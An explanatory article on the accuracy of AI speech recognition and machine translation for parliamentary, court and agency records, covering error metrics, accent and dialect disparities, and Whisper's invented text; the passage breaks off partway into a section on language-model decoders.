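# Reliability of AI transcription and translation in legislative and legal records

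## Official records, speech recognition and machine translation

An official record is the text that an institution treats as its account of what people said or decided. Parliaments publish their debates, courts keep transcripts of hearings, and police forces and public agencies write up interviews. For centuries people did all of this work, but software now does part of it. Speech recognition turns live or recorded speech into text, and machine translation translates text or speech from one language into another. Both make mistakes, and how much a mistake matters depends on the kind of record and how people later use it.

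### The kinds of record

A parliament's official report, often called Hansard, is a lightly edited account of its debates. In Britain the editors take out repetitions and obvious mistakes, and the UK Parliament's *About Hansard (the Official Report)* calls the result "substantially verbatim". The report also lists decisions and how members voted. Erskine May, the standard guide to British parliamentary procedure, limits the editing by defining the report as one that "leaves out nothing that adds to the meaning of the speech" (quoted in Feldman, 2025, *Unfit for Hansard?*). Under the Parliament of Australia's *Hansard Mission Statement*, editors should make members' speeches in the chamber readable but mostly keep committee witnesses' exact words, grammatical or not. In 1998 a member complained that the report of an exchange did not match what the Prime Minister had said, and the Speaker answered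 with the Erskine May definition (Hansard, *Official Report*).

A court transcript leaves less room for editing. It is usually the work of a court reporter, the person who makes or certifies the record of a hearing. Under the 2007 text of *28 USC 753*, US federal trial courts may record their sessions by shorthand, sound recording or another approved method. Once the reporter attaches a certificate, the transcript counts as correct until someone shows otherwise. States write their own rules on certification.

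Appeal courts depend on the transcript because their judges did not hear the witnesses testify. The law firm Robins Kaplan explains that US appeal courts work from a closed record, made up of the papers and exhibits from the trial court, the transcript, and a list of docket entries. *FRAP 10. The Record On Appeal*, the Second Circuit's 2009 publication of the federal rule, requires a party who argues that a finding went against the evidence to supply the transcript of all the evidence on that point. If no transcript exists, the appellant may write a statement of what happened from the best available means, including memory, and the trial court settles any dispute over it. Appeal judges will therefore take a wrong word in the transcript as what the witness said, unless somebody notices the error and asks for a correction.

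Human reporters get words wrong too. In the Second Circuit's *United States of America, Appellee, v. Edward Carter and Odessa Slater, Appellants* (1965), a reporter dictating from indistinct notes had turned a detective's "whereupon" into "where Bob", inserting a man's name into the testimony. The trial judge refused a mistrial but allowed more time for closing arguments, and the appeal court agreed that a certified transcript can be corrected. The reporter could fix the error because he still had his notes.

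A sound recording serves the same purpose better, since nobody has interpreted it yet, but people take a long time to transcribe it. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) cites a figure of four to ten times the length of the recording. This is probably one reason why most people who use a record read it and never listen.

Minutes record what a meeting decided and omit most of what people said. Case notes are an official's own account of an interview or visit, and the next official to open the file may make a decision based on them. Software used for these records sometimes transcribes speech and then summarises the transcript, as the British Ministry of Justice's tool Justice Transcribe does for probation meetings. Harrington and colleagues point out that the person checking the output of such tools may look only at the summary, so an error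 in the transcript can reach the file unnoticed.

### From sound to words

The textbook chapter *Automatic Speech Recognition* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes how Whisper, an open speech recognition system from OpenAI, works. Many current systems follow a similar plan. Whisper processes thirty seconds of audio at a time. It cuts the audio into 3,000 slices of 25 milliseconds, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds, and measures the energy of each slice in 128 frequency bands. A small network that looks for patterns across neighbouring slices reduces these to 1,500, one for every 20 milliseconds. Before the system produces any words, a larger network, the encoder, converts each of the 1,500 into a list of numbers that reflects both that slice and the sound around it.

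The decoder, a second large network, supplies them. It writes the transcript one piece at a time, each piece being a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each piece in its vocabulary, given the encoded sound X and the pieces it has already written. The probability of a whole transcript is the product of the steps:

P(y₁ … yₙ | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | y₁, X) × … × P(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, X)

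The simplest procedure takes the most probable next piece of text at each step. Whisper can also keep several partial transcripts and choose among them at the end, a method called beam search.

The textbook calls the decoder "essentially a conditional language model", meaning that it predicts the next piece of text from both the sound and the text so far. Clear speech rules out nearly every word but one. When a speaker mumbles or a door slams, several words fit the sound about equally well, so the decoder picks the one that best fits the words it has already written.

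Developers often strengthen the pull of language on purpose, because plain text is much easier to collect than speech with matching transcripts. They take a set of candidate transcripts and rescore each one, Y, with a separate language model:

score(Y) = (1/|Y|) × log P(Y | X) + λ × log P_LM(Y)

Here |Y| is the length of the transcript in characters and λ is a weight that the developers tune. The second term does not contain X, so it raises the score of an ordinary sentence whatever the recording contains. Newer systems use a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, as the decoder. *SpecASR* (2025) notes that the part of these systems that processes the audio is typically a small fraction of the whole system.

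Harrington and colleagues show the effect on real speech. They ran CrisperWhisper, a variant of Whisper, on recordings of thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester, made in a quiet room with a microphone at each speaker's neck. The software made a harmless change from "for long time" to "for a long time", but it also changed "I did look at that" to "I didn't look at that". The researchers could not make out 69 stretches of speech themselves. The software wrote words for 57 of them and skipped the other 12 without marking a gap, where a careful human transcriber would have written "inaudible".

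Most wrong words in that study still sounded something like the right ones. A hallucination, by contrast, is fluent output with no basis in what anyone said or wrote. Harrington and colleagues use the term only for longer stretches of added text that match the recording in neither sound nor meaning. Translation software can also hallucinate, and the encyclopedia entry *Machine translation* (2026) describes such output as "not licensed by the input".

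### Translation and context

A standard translation system has the same two parts, but its input is text instead of sound. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Machine Translation* that the encoder processes the source sentence and the decoder writes the target sentence piece by piece, with each piece depending on the source and on the translation so far. The word order can change, as when "The green witch arrived" becomes "Llegó la bruja verde", with the verb first and the colour last.

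Machine translation systems learn from parallel texts, texts that exist in two or more languages, and official records are a major source of them. The Europarl collection, drawn from the proceedings of the European Parliament, has between 400,000 and 2 million sentences for each of 21 languages. Most of the world's languages have no large collection of this kind. They are called low-resource languages because they have little text or recorded speech for training software.

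Translating a word correctly often requires context. German uses *Wand* for a wall inside a building and *Mauer* for a wall outside. Mandarin has separate words for an older and a younger brother. Spanish, Chinese and Japanese often leave out the pronoun that English requires. If a witness says in Spanish "Llegó con un cuchillo" (somebody arrived with a knife), the English version needs "he" or "she", and the translator can learn which only from an earlier sentence.

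Many translation systems have worked sentence by sentence, ignoring what earlier sentences said. Developers are moving away from this approach. *North Small Translate* (2026), a paper on a commercial translation model, reports that the 2026 test set of WMT, the yearly conference where developers compare translation systems, consists of whole documents. But a whole document helps only if it contains the information needed to translate it. Some languages have separate words for older and younger brothers, for example, and an interview may never mention which brother is older. A human interpreter in the room can ask, while software that simply translates the text has to pick a word.

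### Word error rate

To score a transcript, researchers compare it with a reference transcript, a careful human transcript of the same speech. They line up the two texts and count the fewest changes that would turn one into the other. A wrong word is a substitution (S), a missing word a deletion (D) and an added word an insertion (I). With N words in the reference transcript:

word error rate = 100 × (S + D + I) / N

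In one example from Jurafsky and Martin's chapter on speech recognition, a caller's "I left the portable phone upstairs last night" became "I love to portable form of stores last night". The full utterance had 13 words, and the output had six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion, a word error rate of 76.9%. Because insertions count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%.

Current systems do far better. In the public test results that Harrington and colleagues cite, the leading ones make errors on about 2% of words in read speech and 5 to 12% in spontaneous speech, though the rate is higher for some accents. At 5%, a 10,000-word hearing contains about 500 errors, and the error rate doesn't show where they are.

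In an invented example, a man on trial for taking a van testifies, "He told me that I could borrow the white van." Three systems each make one error in this ten-word sentence.

| Transcript | Error | Word error rate | Effect on the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| He told me that **he** could borrow the white van | Substitution | 10% | The defendant's claim to have had permission disappears |
| He told me I could borrow the white van | Deletion ("that") | 10% | None |
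| He told me that I could **not** borrow the white van | Insertion | 10% | The defendant admits that the owner refused |

With real speech too, a transcript that changes the meaning can get a better word error rate than one that preserves it. *SMART* (2026) compares two systems' transcripts of one sentence from a collection of recorded talks. One transcript dropped a "not", which changed the meaning. The other kept the "not" but added some filler words, which gave it a worse word error rate than the first.

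Before counting errors, researchers usually standardise both texts, removing "um" and "uh" and treating "I'm" and "I am" as the same. This suits an official report, whose editors would cut the hesitations anyway, but it suits a police interview less well because a lawyer may want to know that the suspect hesitated.

Other measures are meant to score meaning. BERTScore, for example, converts words into lists of numbers and uses them to calculate how close the two texts are. Harrington and colleagues find such scores hard to interpret, because the harm an error does depends mostly on its context. The choice of measure also matters to buyers. *Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which systems ranked significantly differently depending on the measure.

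### Speaker attribution

Any record of more than one person also needs speaker attribution, which means assigning each remark to the person who said it. The standard formula for word error rate doesn't measure this, because it compares only the words and not the names beside them. If a barrister says "You signed it" and the witness says "No", a transcript that attributes both remarks to the witness has a word error rate of zero.

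Researchers have built separate measures for conversations. One of them joins everything each speaker said, tries every way of matching the system's speakers to the real ones, and keeps the match with the fewest errors. Words attributed to the wrong speaker count as mistakes. *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (2025) adds a version that ignores wrong attribution, so the difference between the two scores shows how many errors come from confusing the speakers. Neither score reflects the consequences of a mistake, although, as the paper notes, a missing negation can change the meaning while a missing filler word hardly matters.

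During development, Whisper tended to insert plausible speaker names that were almost always wrong. This happened because many of its training transcripts included the speaker's name, which can rarely be determined from half a minute of audio.

### Scoring a translation

Counting differences from a single reference works less well for translation, because a sentence has many good translations. Evaluators judge whether a translation carries the meaning of the source (adequacy) and whether it reads well in the target language (fluency). Current systems are strong on fluency, and readers who do not know the source language have little else to judge by.

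The oldest automatic measures count overlap with a human translation. BLEU counts shared words and short phrases, and chrF counts shared runs of letters. In a simplified example from Jurafsky and Martin's translation chapter, the reference is "witness for the past" and the output "witness of the past" scores 0.86 out of 1. Getting a small word wrong lowers the score only slightly, much as it does with word error rate. Later measures such as COMET are neural networks that learn to predict the ratings human judges would give. However, *North Small Translate* reports that two widely used ones no longer track human judgement well, and it uses strong language models as judges instead.

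Human marking remains the standard for evaluating machine translation. At WMT (2026), annotators highlight the parts of each translation that contain errors, and their marks are the ground truth for testing automatic error detectors. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that its automatic ranking might favour systems that use quality scores to select their output, and said that the human ranking would replace it.

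Human evaluations of translation quality are also inconsistent. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports low agreement between annotators on detailed error marking. On some tasks, language models agreed with the humans about as well as the humans agreed with one another. Detecting errors automatically is still hard, and *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025) identifies reliable performance across many languages as a major unsolved problem. Courts and asylum offices therefore have the least reliable ways to check translation quality when they work with less common languages.

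## Speech recognition errors by accent and dialect

Speech recognition makes more mistakes with some English accents and dialects than with others. The difference can be large enough that two witnesses in the same hearing get transcripts of very different quality. Published error rates are averages over all the speakers in a test, so they may not reflect the accuracy for the few people a trial or interview depends on.

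### Black and white speakers in 2020

Later research starts from Koenecke, Nam and colleagues' *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), though its results no longer describe any current product. The study tested speech recognition services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The Black speakers came from Princeville, a rural community in North Carolina; Washington, DC; and Rochester, New York. The white speakers came from Sacramento and Humboldt County in California. Linguists had collected the interviews to study dialect, and the researchers compared each service's output with expert human transcripts.

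The researchers extracted clips of 5 to 50 seconds in which only the interviewee spoke. Age and gender also affect error rates, so they matched the two groups on both. They used a statistical model to estimate how likely each clip was to come from a Black speaker, given the speaker's age and gender and the clip's length, then paired clips from the two groups that had almost the same estimate. This left 2,141 clips for each group, 19.8 hours in all.

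Averaged over the five systems, the word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft had the lowest rates (27% and 15%) and Apple the highest (45% and 23%). Black men had the highest average rate of any group, at 41%. Transcripts with an error rate above 50% are close to useless, and 23% of the audio segments from Black speakers exceeded that rate, compared with 1.6% of those from white speakers.

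Vocabulary did not explain the gap, since the systems could produce at least 98% of the words each group used. The researchers also found 206 short phrases, such as "and then a lot of the", that a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said. Microsoft's error rate on these was 13% for Black speakers and 7% for white speakers, and Apple's was 28% and 12%. Because the words were identical, the difference had to come from how the phrases sounded.

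The gap in error rates between Black and white speakers could have come from region or recording quality. The white speakers were all Californians, the Black speakers all lived in the East, and the Princeville interviews were on cassette tape from 2004. Washington and Rochester are easier to compare because both sets of interviews were digital recordings from 2016. The median error rate was 31% for Black speakers in Washington but 20% for those in Rochester, close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento. Rochester's speakers also used about half as many features of African American English per word as Washington's. Dialect therefore probably accounts for much of the gap, and a Black speaker who uses few dialect features may get a transcript about as accurate as a white speaker's.

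### Sixteen systems from 2021 to 2025

Speech recognition has improved a great deal since then, and the gap might have closed by itself. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 systems, some of them versions of the same product. They ranged from Mozilla's DeepSpeech (October 2021) to Meta's Omnilingual (November 2025) and included Whisper, NVIDIA's Canary and Google's Chirp 3. The tests used eight datasets from four collections of accented English, none of which the systems' developers had used in their own published tests.

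For each dataset they defined the gap as a difference between two error rates:

gap = word error rate for the worst-served accent − word error rate for the standard accent

Metzger and colleagues compare error rates for the standard accent and the worst-served accent, which is the one with the highest average error rate in each dataset. The standard accent is mainstream American English or, in the collection from Britain and Ireland, Southern English. Averaged over the whole period, the gap ranged from 9 points for Irish speakers to 26 points for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince* in English. These gaps are worst cases, and in one collection with 22 accents, most speakers will have faced a smaller gap than the one reported.

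The gap shrank by a statistically significant amount over successive systems in only two datasets. This was measured by the correlation between order of release and size of the gap, where −1 would mean that the gap shrank with every new system. In the British and Irish collection (−0.75), each of the last four systems widened the gap again, and the newest was back at the 9-point average. The other dataset was L2-Arctic (−0.60), in which students at Iowa State University read English sentences. Even the system that did best with its Vietnamese speakers had an error rate 10 points higher for them than for the standard accent.

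The gap failed to close elsewhere because progress kept reversing. Metzger and colleagues took every pair of systems in which the later one did worse than the earlier one and averaged the increase in the error rate. These are the average setbacks, in percentage points:

| Recordings | Worst-served accent | Setback for that accent | Setback for the standard accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2-Arctic, read sentences | Vietnamese | 11.4 | 3.9 |
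| L2-Arctic, unscripted | Korean | 9.8 | 7.5 |
| Speech Accent Archive, one set passage | Korean | 11.7 | 11.6 |
| OpenSLR83, Britain and Ireland | Irish | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| ALLSSTAR, *The Little Prince* | Vietnamese | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| ALLSSTAR, Declaration of Human Rights | Cantonese | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| ALLSSTAR, short sentences, list 1 | Nkore | 11.8 | 2.3 |
| ALLSSTAR, short sentences, list 2 | Nkore | 14.1 | 2.7 |

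The difference between the two accents was statistically significant in every row except the Speech Accent Archive and OpenSLR83.

The largest single setback, 65 points, was between a Whisper model from December 2022 and MMS, which Meta released five months later, on short sentences read by speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language. The models come from different companies, and Meta built MMS mainly to cover more languages, so the figure is relevant to a court that changes supplier rather than one that updates its existing product. When a Korean speaker read "please call Stella, ask her to bring these things", Whisper transcribed the sentence correctly, while the MMS transcript began "please costella escr to bring these things". A court that tested both systems only on standard accents would have seen a much smaller difference.

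Metzger and colleagues blame these errors on the tests that developers choose. The technical reports for these systems list 61 evaluations, of which only 12 use data meant to cover a range of accents. The reports for three systems include no accent test. The tests always include Mainstream American English, so a developer notices when a new model gets worse at it.

Seven of the eight datasets consist of people reading aloud, mostly students and other volunteers who speak English as a second language. Read speech is easier to transcribe than an answer under cross-examination, so error rates in a courtroom will probably be higher. Metzger and colleagues report a wider gap, about 20 points, on unscripted speech, but that dataset has only 22 samples, and the standard accent in it is a single recording by one of the researchers.

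### Which sounds and grammar cause errors

African American English has its own consistent rules of pronunciation and grammar, and researchers have begun to measure which of them cause speech recognition errors. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, examined one feature of pronunciation and one of grammar. Speakers often drop the last consonant of a cluster, so that "test" sounds like "tes". They may also leave out "is" or "are", as in "she happy", but they keep the past-tense "was" and "were".

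The researchers tested five freely available systems on 10,036 utterances (stretches of speech between pauses) by 223 speakers. The recordings came from an expanded version of the collection that Koenecke and colleagues had used for their Black speakers. Error rates ranged from 28.5%, for the smallest version of Whisper, to 56.4%.

Error rates rose most when speakers left out "is" or "are". In all five systems, utterances without the verb had error rates 9.7 to 13.6 points higher than utterances with it. Dropping a consonant from a cluster mostly affected recognition of that word. The odds that a system got the word exactly right were 1.2 to 2.2 times higher when the speaker pronounced the whole cluster. The error rate for the utterance rose by at most 3.2 points, and for four of the five systems that increase disappeared in an analysis that counted each utterance only once. When an utterance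 had both features, the increase in errors was about the sum of the two separate effects.

The consonant result may be too low. Software labeled which clusters the speakers had reduced, and two people who checked a sample by ear agreed with each other only 60% of the time. Labeling mistakes would make a real effect look smaller.

The decoder may partly explain the missing verb, because it favours word sequences that were common in its training data. Koenecke and colleagues measured how unexpected such sentences were under GPT-2, an early language model, using perplexity, which is roughly the number of ways a sentence could reasonably continue according to the model. "He a pastor" scored 305, compared with 67 for "he's a pastor". Language models are trained on little African American English. Mojarad and Tang cite an estimate that it makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in open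 collections of training text, and that common quality filters remove it more often than mainstream English.

This can be reconciled with the 2020 finding that pronunciation was to blame, because dialect features of pronunciation occurred more often than those of grammar. In 150 of the 2020 stretches of speech, averaging 47 words each, a linguist marked an average of 3.5 dialect features of pronunciation and only 0.5 of grammar. A feature that adds few errors each time but recurs in nearly every sentence can add more errors overall than one that adds many but appears only occasionally. Mojarad and Tang cannot say how much each feature contributes overall, because they selected only utterances in which at least one of the two features could occur.

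The scoring also affects the result, because the reference transcripts keep the speaker's grammar and a system that turns "she happy" into "she is happy" is counted as making an error. Mojarad and Tang did not check how many of the extra errors were grammatical corrections like this. An editor of parliamentary debates would probably make the same change on purpose, while a court reporter should not.

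Within each model family, the larger or better-trained version made fewer errors overall, but its errors increased at least as much when a verb was missing. All five systems are old or small, so it is unclear from the study how the large commercial systems of 2026 would perform.

There is less evidence for other American groups. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 native English speakers, four from each of four groups, who were all long-term residents of the Pacific Northwest. Using speakers from a single region avoids the main weakness of the 2020 study. The participants read words inside a fixed phrase, "write … today", and the researchers ran the speech recognition systems in 2022.

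| Speakers | Amazon | Google | Apple | IBM | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7% | 16% | 14% | 21% | 15% |
| African American | 9% | 26% | 24% | 21% | 20% |
| Yakama | 12% | 23% | 24% | 23% | 21% |
| Chicano | 13% | 21% | 24% | 35% | 23% |

White speakers had the lowest error rate in every system except IBM's, where African American speakers did equally well. The choice of system often mattered more than the speaker's group. Amazon's highest error rate, for Chicano speakers, was lower than any other company's rate for white speakers.

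Scott and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to vowels. Some speakers pronounce "cot" and "caught" differently, while many others in the region pronounce them alike, and the software would write "caught" as "cot". Others pronounce "pen" and "pin" alike, and the software confused those too. The software did make these errors, but the counts behind the conclusion are tiny. With Apple's system, 13 of the 1,854 errors for African American speakers coincided with one of the three features the researchers give counts for. The paper's tables are also inconsistent about how many speakers each group had. The error rates are more reliable than the explanation, but they are still rough because each group had only four people.

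### Test scores, live conversation and court reporters

Buyers of speech recognition usually see error rates very different from those measured on accented speech. Canary, released in July 2025, had an error rate of about 5% on the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of systems. Metzger and colleagues found that on two sets of readings by Nkore speakers, its error rate was 6.7 and 10.1 percentage points higher than that of Whisper models from 2022. One of the Whisper models transcribed "draw me a sheep" correctly, while Canary wrote "turn me a say".

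Live conversation can be even harder to transcribe. *Decoding disparities*, a December 2024 study, tested four systems on visits by nurses to Black and white patients at home. The most accurate, Amazon's general transcription service, had an average error rate of 59% and a median of 39%. When someone said fewer than five words, as witnesses often do in cross-examination, the rate was 86%, compared with 37% for remarks of more than eleven words. The main reason was that the software attributed correctly recognised words to the wrong speaker, often when people talked fast or over each other.

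Human reporters, the obvious alternative, also have trouble with dialect. Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues (2019), in *Testifying While Black*, tested Philadelphia court reporters. The bodies that certify American court reporters require 95% or 98% accuracy but do not test how well reporters handle nonstandard dialects. A shorter account by Jones and Kalbfeld, with the same title, describes the experiment in more detail. They recruited 27 reporters, a third of the city's official pool. Nine speakers of African American English from Philadelphia, Harlem and Jersey City read out 83 sentences from real speech, most of them chosen for their grammar. Each reporter heard every sentence twice, with ten seconds of silence to write it down, and then had to paraphrase it in "classroom English". The reporters said the sound was better than they were used to in court.

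On average, the court reporters got 82.9% of the words and 59.5% of the sentences right. None reached 95%. The best managed 91.2% and the worst 58.4%, according to San Quentin News' *Inaccuracy of court records deprives people of constitutional rights*. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Study shows court reporters transcribe testimony by African Americans incorrectly* (2019) reports a total of 2,241 transcriptions, with 27 reporters each transcribing 83 sentences. Errors in 31% of the transcriptions changed who did what, when or where. The researchers classed 11% as gibberish, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported. Black reporters did not do significantly better than white ones.

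"He don't be in that neighborhood" became "We going to be in this neighborhood", which changes the person and reverses the meaning. "He a delivery man" became "he's Larry, man". Some of the gibberish contained raw shorthand codes, so a reader would at least notice the error. Speech recognition errors are rarely so obvious, because the wrong words usually form a readable sentence.

The reporters correctly paraphrased only about a third of the sentences, so misunderstanding was a large part of the problem. Jones and Kalbfeld describe an American appeal that turned partly on the words "he finna shoot me", where "finna" means "about to". The judge held that the tense could not be determined without a form of "to be". But speakers of African American English can drop "is" and not "was", so the words mean "he is about to shoot me". A transcript that inserted "was" would have given the wrong tense.

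The experiment probably understates how accurately reporters transcribe a whole hearing. They heard isolated sentences, most of which contained a difficult construction, whereas real testimony provides context and includes many easier sentences. In court, a reporter can also ask a witness to repeat an answer, although Jones and Kalbfeld write that courts discourage this in practice. No study cited here tested reporters and software on the same recordings, so these studies don't show whether reporters or software transcribe African American English more accurately.

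### An hour of testimony

Suppose that two witnesses each speak for an hour at 150 words a minute, which makes 9,000 words each. If the software's error rate is 10 points higher for one of them, that witness's transcript contains 900 more errors, an extra one about every four seconds. The rates above give these totals for an hour:

| Speech and transcriber | Error rate | Errors in 9,000 words |
|---|---|---|
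| Canary on the public leaderboard | 5% | 450 |
| Philadelphia court reporters, African American English sentences (Jones and Kalbfeld) | 17.1% | about 1,540 |
| Five commercial systems in 2020, white speakers (Koenecke and colleagues) | 19% | 1,710 |
| Smallest Whisper model, African American English interviews (Mojarad and Tang) | 28.5% | 2,565 |
| Five commercial systems in 2020, Black speakers (Koenecke and colleagues) | 35% | 3,150 |

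The rows come from different kinds of speech, so they give a sense of scale but not a ranking. The reporters' rate is the share of words they got wrong, while the other rates also count added words, including any passages the software invented. Invented passages are a separate risk and may also vary between groups of speakers.

Many of these errors will be harmless, like the missing "that" in the invented van case. But 900 extra errors in a witness's transcript make it more likely that a "not" or a name is lost, and they leave the person correcting it with more to find. Harrington and colleagues' work on men from Bradford and Leicester raises the same concern for British accents.

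Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, surveyed 215 speakers of under-represented American dialects in Atlanta, Miami Beach, Tucson and on the Gulf Coast. Most said they had to adjust constantly to make speech recognition work, for instance by over-pronouncing words or switching to a more standard English. Phone users can make these adjustments because they see the result at once. A witness usually cannot see the transcript while speaking, and may not know there is anything to correct.

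## Text invented by speech recognition systems

Speech recognition systems sometimes write sentences that nobody spoke. These hallucinations are rarer than misheard words, but they are harder to notice because they usually read as smoothly as the rest of the transcript. Researchers have studied them most closely in Whisper, which OpenAI released in September 2022.

### Whisper in 2023

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested Whisper on interviews from AphasiaBank, a research archive, in *Careless Whisper*. Some interviewees had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the rest were a control group without it. They talked about their lives, retold fairy tales and described pictures. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of speech from 437 people into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each, and ran them all through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May.

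Invented text tended to change from one run to the next. The researchers therefore picked out segments where Whisper's two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the human transcript, then checked these by hand. They confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. Over the two runs, 312 transcripts contained invented text, or about four for every hour of speech. The true number was probably higher, because this method misses any sentence that Whisper invented identically both times.

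The researchers judged 38% of the 312 transcripts harmful. Violence, sexual content or stereotypes appeared in 19%, made-up names, relationships or illnesses in 13%, and false authority, such as a video presenter's sign-off, in 8%. One speaker said that a woman's father thought he could climb a tree and bring down little Fluffy. Whisper added "The others sat next to her and fondled her." Another transcript of the same sentence ended with "That's my daughter." After a remark about a boy and an umbrella, Whisper added several sentences, including the words "so he killed a number of people".

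Whisper invented text in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% from the control group. After the groups were matched on age, education and other characteristics, the rates were 1.8% and 1.1%. People with aphasia pause more, and 41% of their recorded time contained no voice, compared with 15% for the control group. In both groups, invented text was more common with longer pauses. The researchers expect the same problem for very old people and people speaking a second language, but did not test either group.

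A rate of about 1% adds up over a long recording. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) reports invented sentences in 4 of 16 transcripts of whole conversations. In one, a woman described her mother's death, and the system added a German sentence meaning "My wife, whom I loved so much."

### Later versions and other systems

These figures are for Whisper as it was in spring 2023. When Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 segments again that December, only 12 produced invented text. Most of that drop can't be due to chance, since 83% of the spring runs on those segments had contained invented text. The researchers attribute the drop to an update that OpenAI made in late November.

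They found no comparable invented text when Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI transcribed the same 187 segments, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. However, they had chosen those segments because Whisper failed on them, which favoured its competitors. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison, using transcripts that all six services had produced in October 2023. Again only Whisper invented text, in at least 0.9% of recordings, and 53 of the 56 confirmed cases came from speakers with aphasia.

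Speech recognition systems other than Whisper also invent text. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) ran four versions of Whisper and three NVIDIA systems on recordings of companies' earnings calls. They kept 3,611 clips, chosen mainly because the systems disagreed about them most, and paid annotators to mark every word with no basis in the sound. All seven systems invented text, in 21% to 44% of the clips, with NVIDIA's systems at 30% to 34%. Everyday rates are far lower because these clips were chosen to be hard.

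One of the four Whisper versions was CrisperWhisper, which its developers had retrained to transcribe word for word. In their own test, reported in *CrisperWhisper* (2024), it invented no harmful text on the AphasiaBank files that Koenecke and colleagues had identified, but it got stuck repeating itself on 10 of them. Its rate on the earnings calls was the lowest of the seven but still 21%.

General-purpose audio models can also invent speech. *HalluAudio* (2026) gives the example of a clip with no intelligible speech, paired with the question "What does the speaker say in the recording?" GPT-4o-Audio-Preview answered with a remark about tuition costs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered, "She asked if I had seen the movie." The question assumes that someone is speaking, which may have encouraged these answers.

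### Use in sensitive records

Whisper was already widely used when its tendency to invent text became public. *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024), an Associated Press investigation published in October 2024, drew on interviews with more than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers. Mei and colleagues cite its finding that Nabla, a medical tool built on Whisper, had transcribed over 7 million doctors' visits. According to the version in Fortune (2024), engineers had never seen another transcription tool hallucinate as much. OpenAI replied that it continually studies how to reduce hallucinations.

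Fortune's report also notes that Oracle and Microsoft offer Whisper in their cloud services, so an agency may be using it without knowing. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports that the most popular version, large-v3, has about 4.6 million downloads a month, roughly eight times as many as its nearest open rival.

Developers also use Whisper to transcribe large collections of recordings and train other systems on the transcripts, usually after filtering out obvious hallucinations. Zolkepli argues that this filtering removes examples that could teach the new system to write nothing when nobody speaks. NVIDIA trained a later version of Canary on such a collection and added recordings without speech to reduce hallucinations.

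### Why silence turns into sentences

Whisper's decoder chooses each piece of text from the encoded sound X and the text it has already written. If X contains only the hum of a ventilator, it favours no word over any other, and the probability at each step is roughly:

P(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, X) ≈ P(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Whisper's decoder is an ordinary text predictor, which continues with whatever usually comes next. The correct transcript of silence is empty, so the decoder has to stop before writing its first word, and Whisper is bad at this. Zolkepli tested Whisper large-v3 on 42 clips of faint background noise. It wrote words for 62% of the clips and at least a punctuation mark for all of them.

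Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, tested a version of Whisper on 301,317 recordings without speech, such as animal noises, machine sounds and static. It produced text for 40% of them. "Thank you" made up a quarter of these outputs and "thanks for watching" another tenth, and some were subtitle credits. These phrases probably come from captions of online videos in Whisper's training data.

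They then added such sounds to 80 short recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly. Ten seconds of added sound produced detectable inventions or loops in 12% of the results, and thirty seconds did so in 45%. Silence was nearly as bad as noise. Using beam search with five candidate transcripts instead of one raised the rate from 20% to 28%.

Speech recognition systems also invent more text when the speech is unfamiliar. Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, tested 20 systems on audiobooks and on different material, including meetings, medical consultations, air traffic control and the US Supreme Court. Hallucination increased with distribution shift, the measured difference between each collection and the audiobooks, with a correlation of 0.91.

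The encoder, which processes the sound, also plays a role in hallucination. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) switched off parts of the encoder in two systems. Skipping a middle layer changed little, but skipping the last one altered the transcript of nearly every recording. They treat this loss of connection to the sound as something that makes hallucination possible but does not fully explain it.

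The rate of invented text depends heavily on the type of recording. Zolkepli searched several collections for clips whose transcripts contained long repetitions, or contained words although a speech detector found no voice. The rate was 2.94% for meetings recorded with distant microphones and 0.05% for parliamentary speeches. The parliamentary figure probably understates the rate for a full day's sitting, because collections like this one usually contain only the stretches where someone is speaking. A full sitting also has pauses, interruptions and votes.

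### Systems built on large language models

Many newer systems replace the decoder with a large language model trained on far more text, which could make them more likely to invent words. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) compared nine systems of three designs. One had no language model and turned sound directly into letters, three were versions of Whisper, and five used a large language model as the decoder. The study tested them on about 43,000 short recordings of people reading English sentences, with information on the speakers' accents or ethnic groups.

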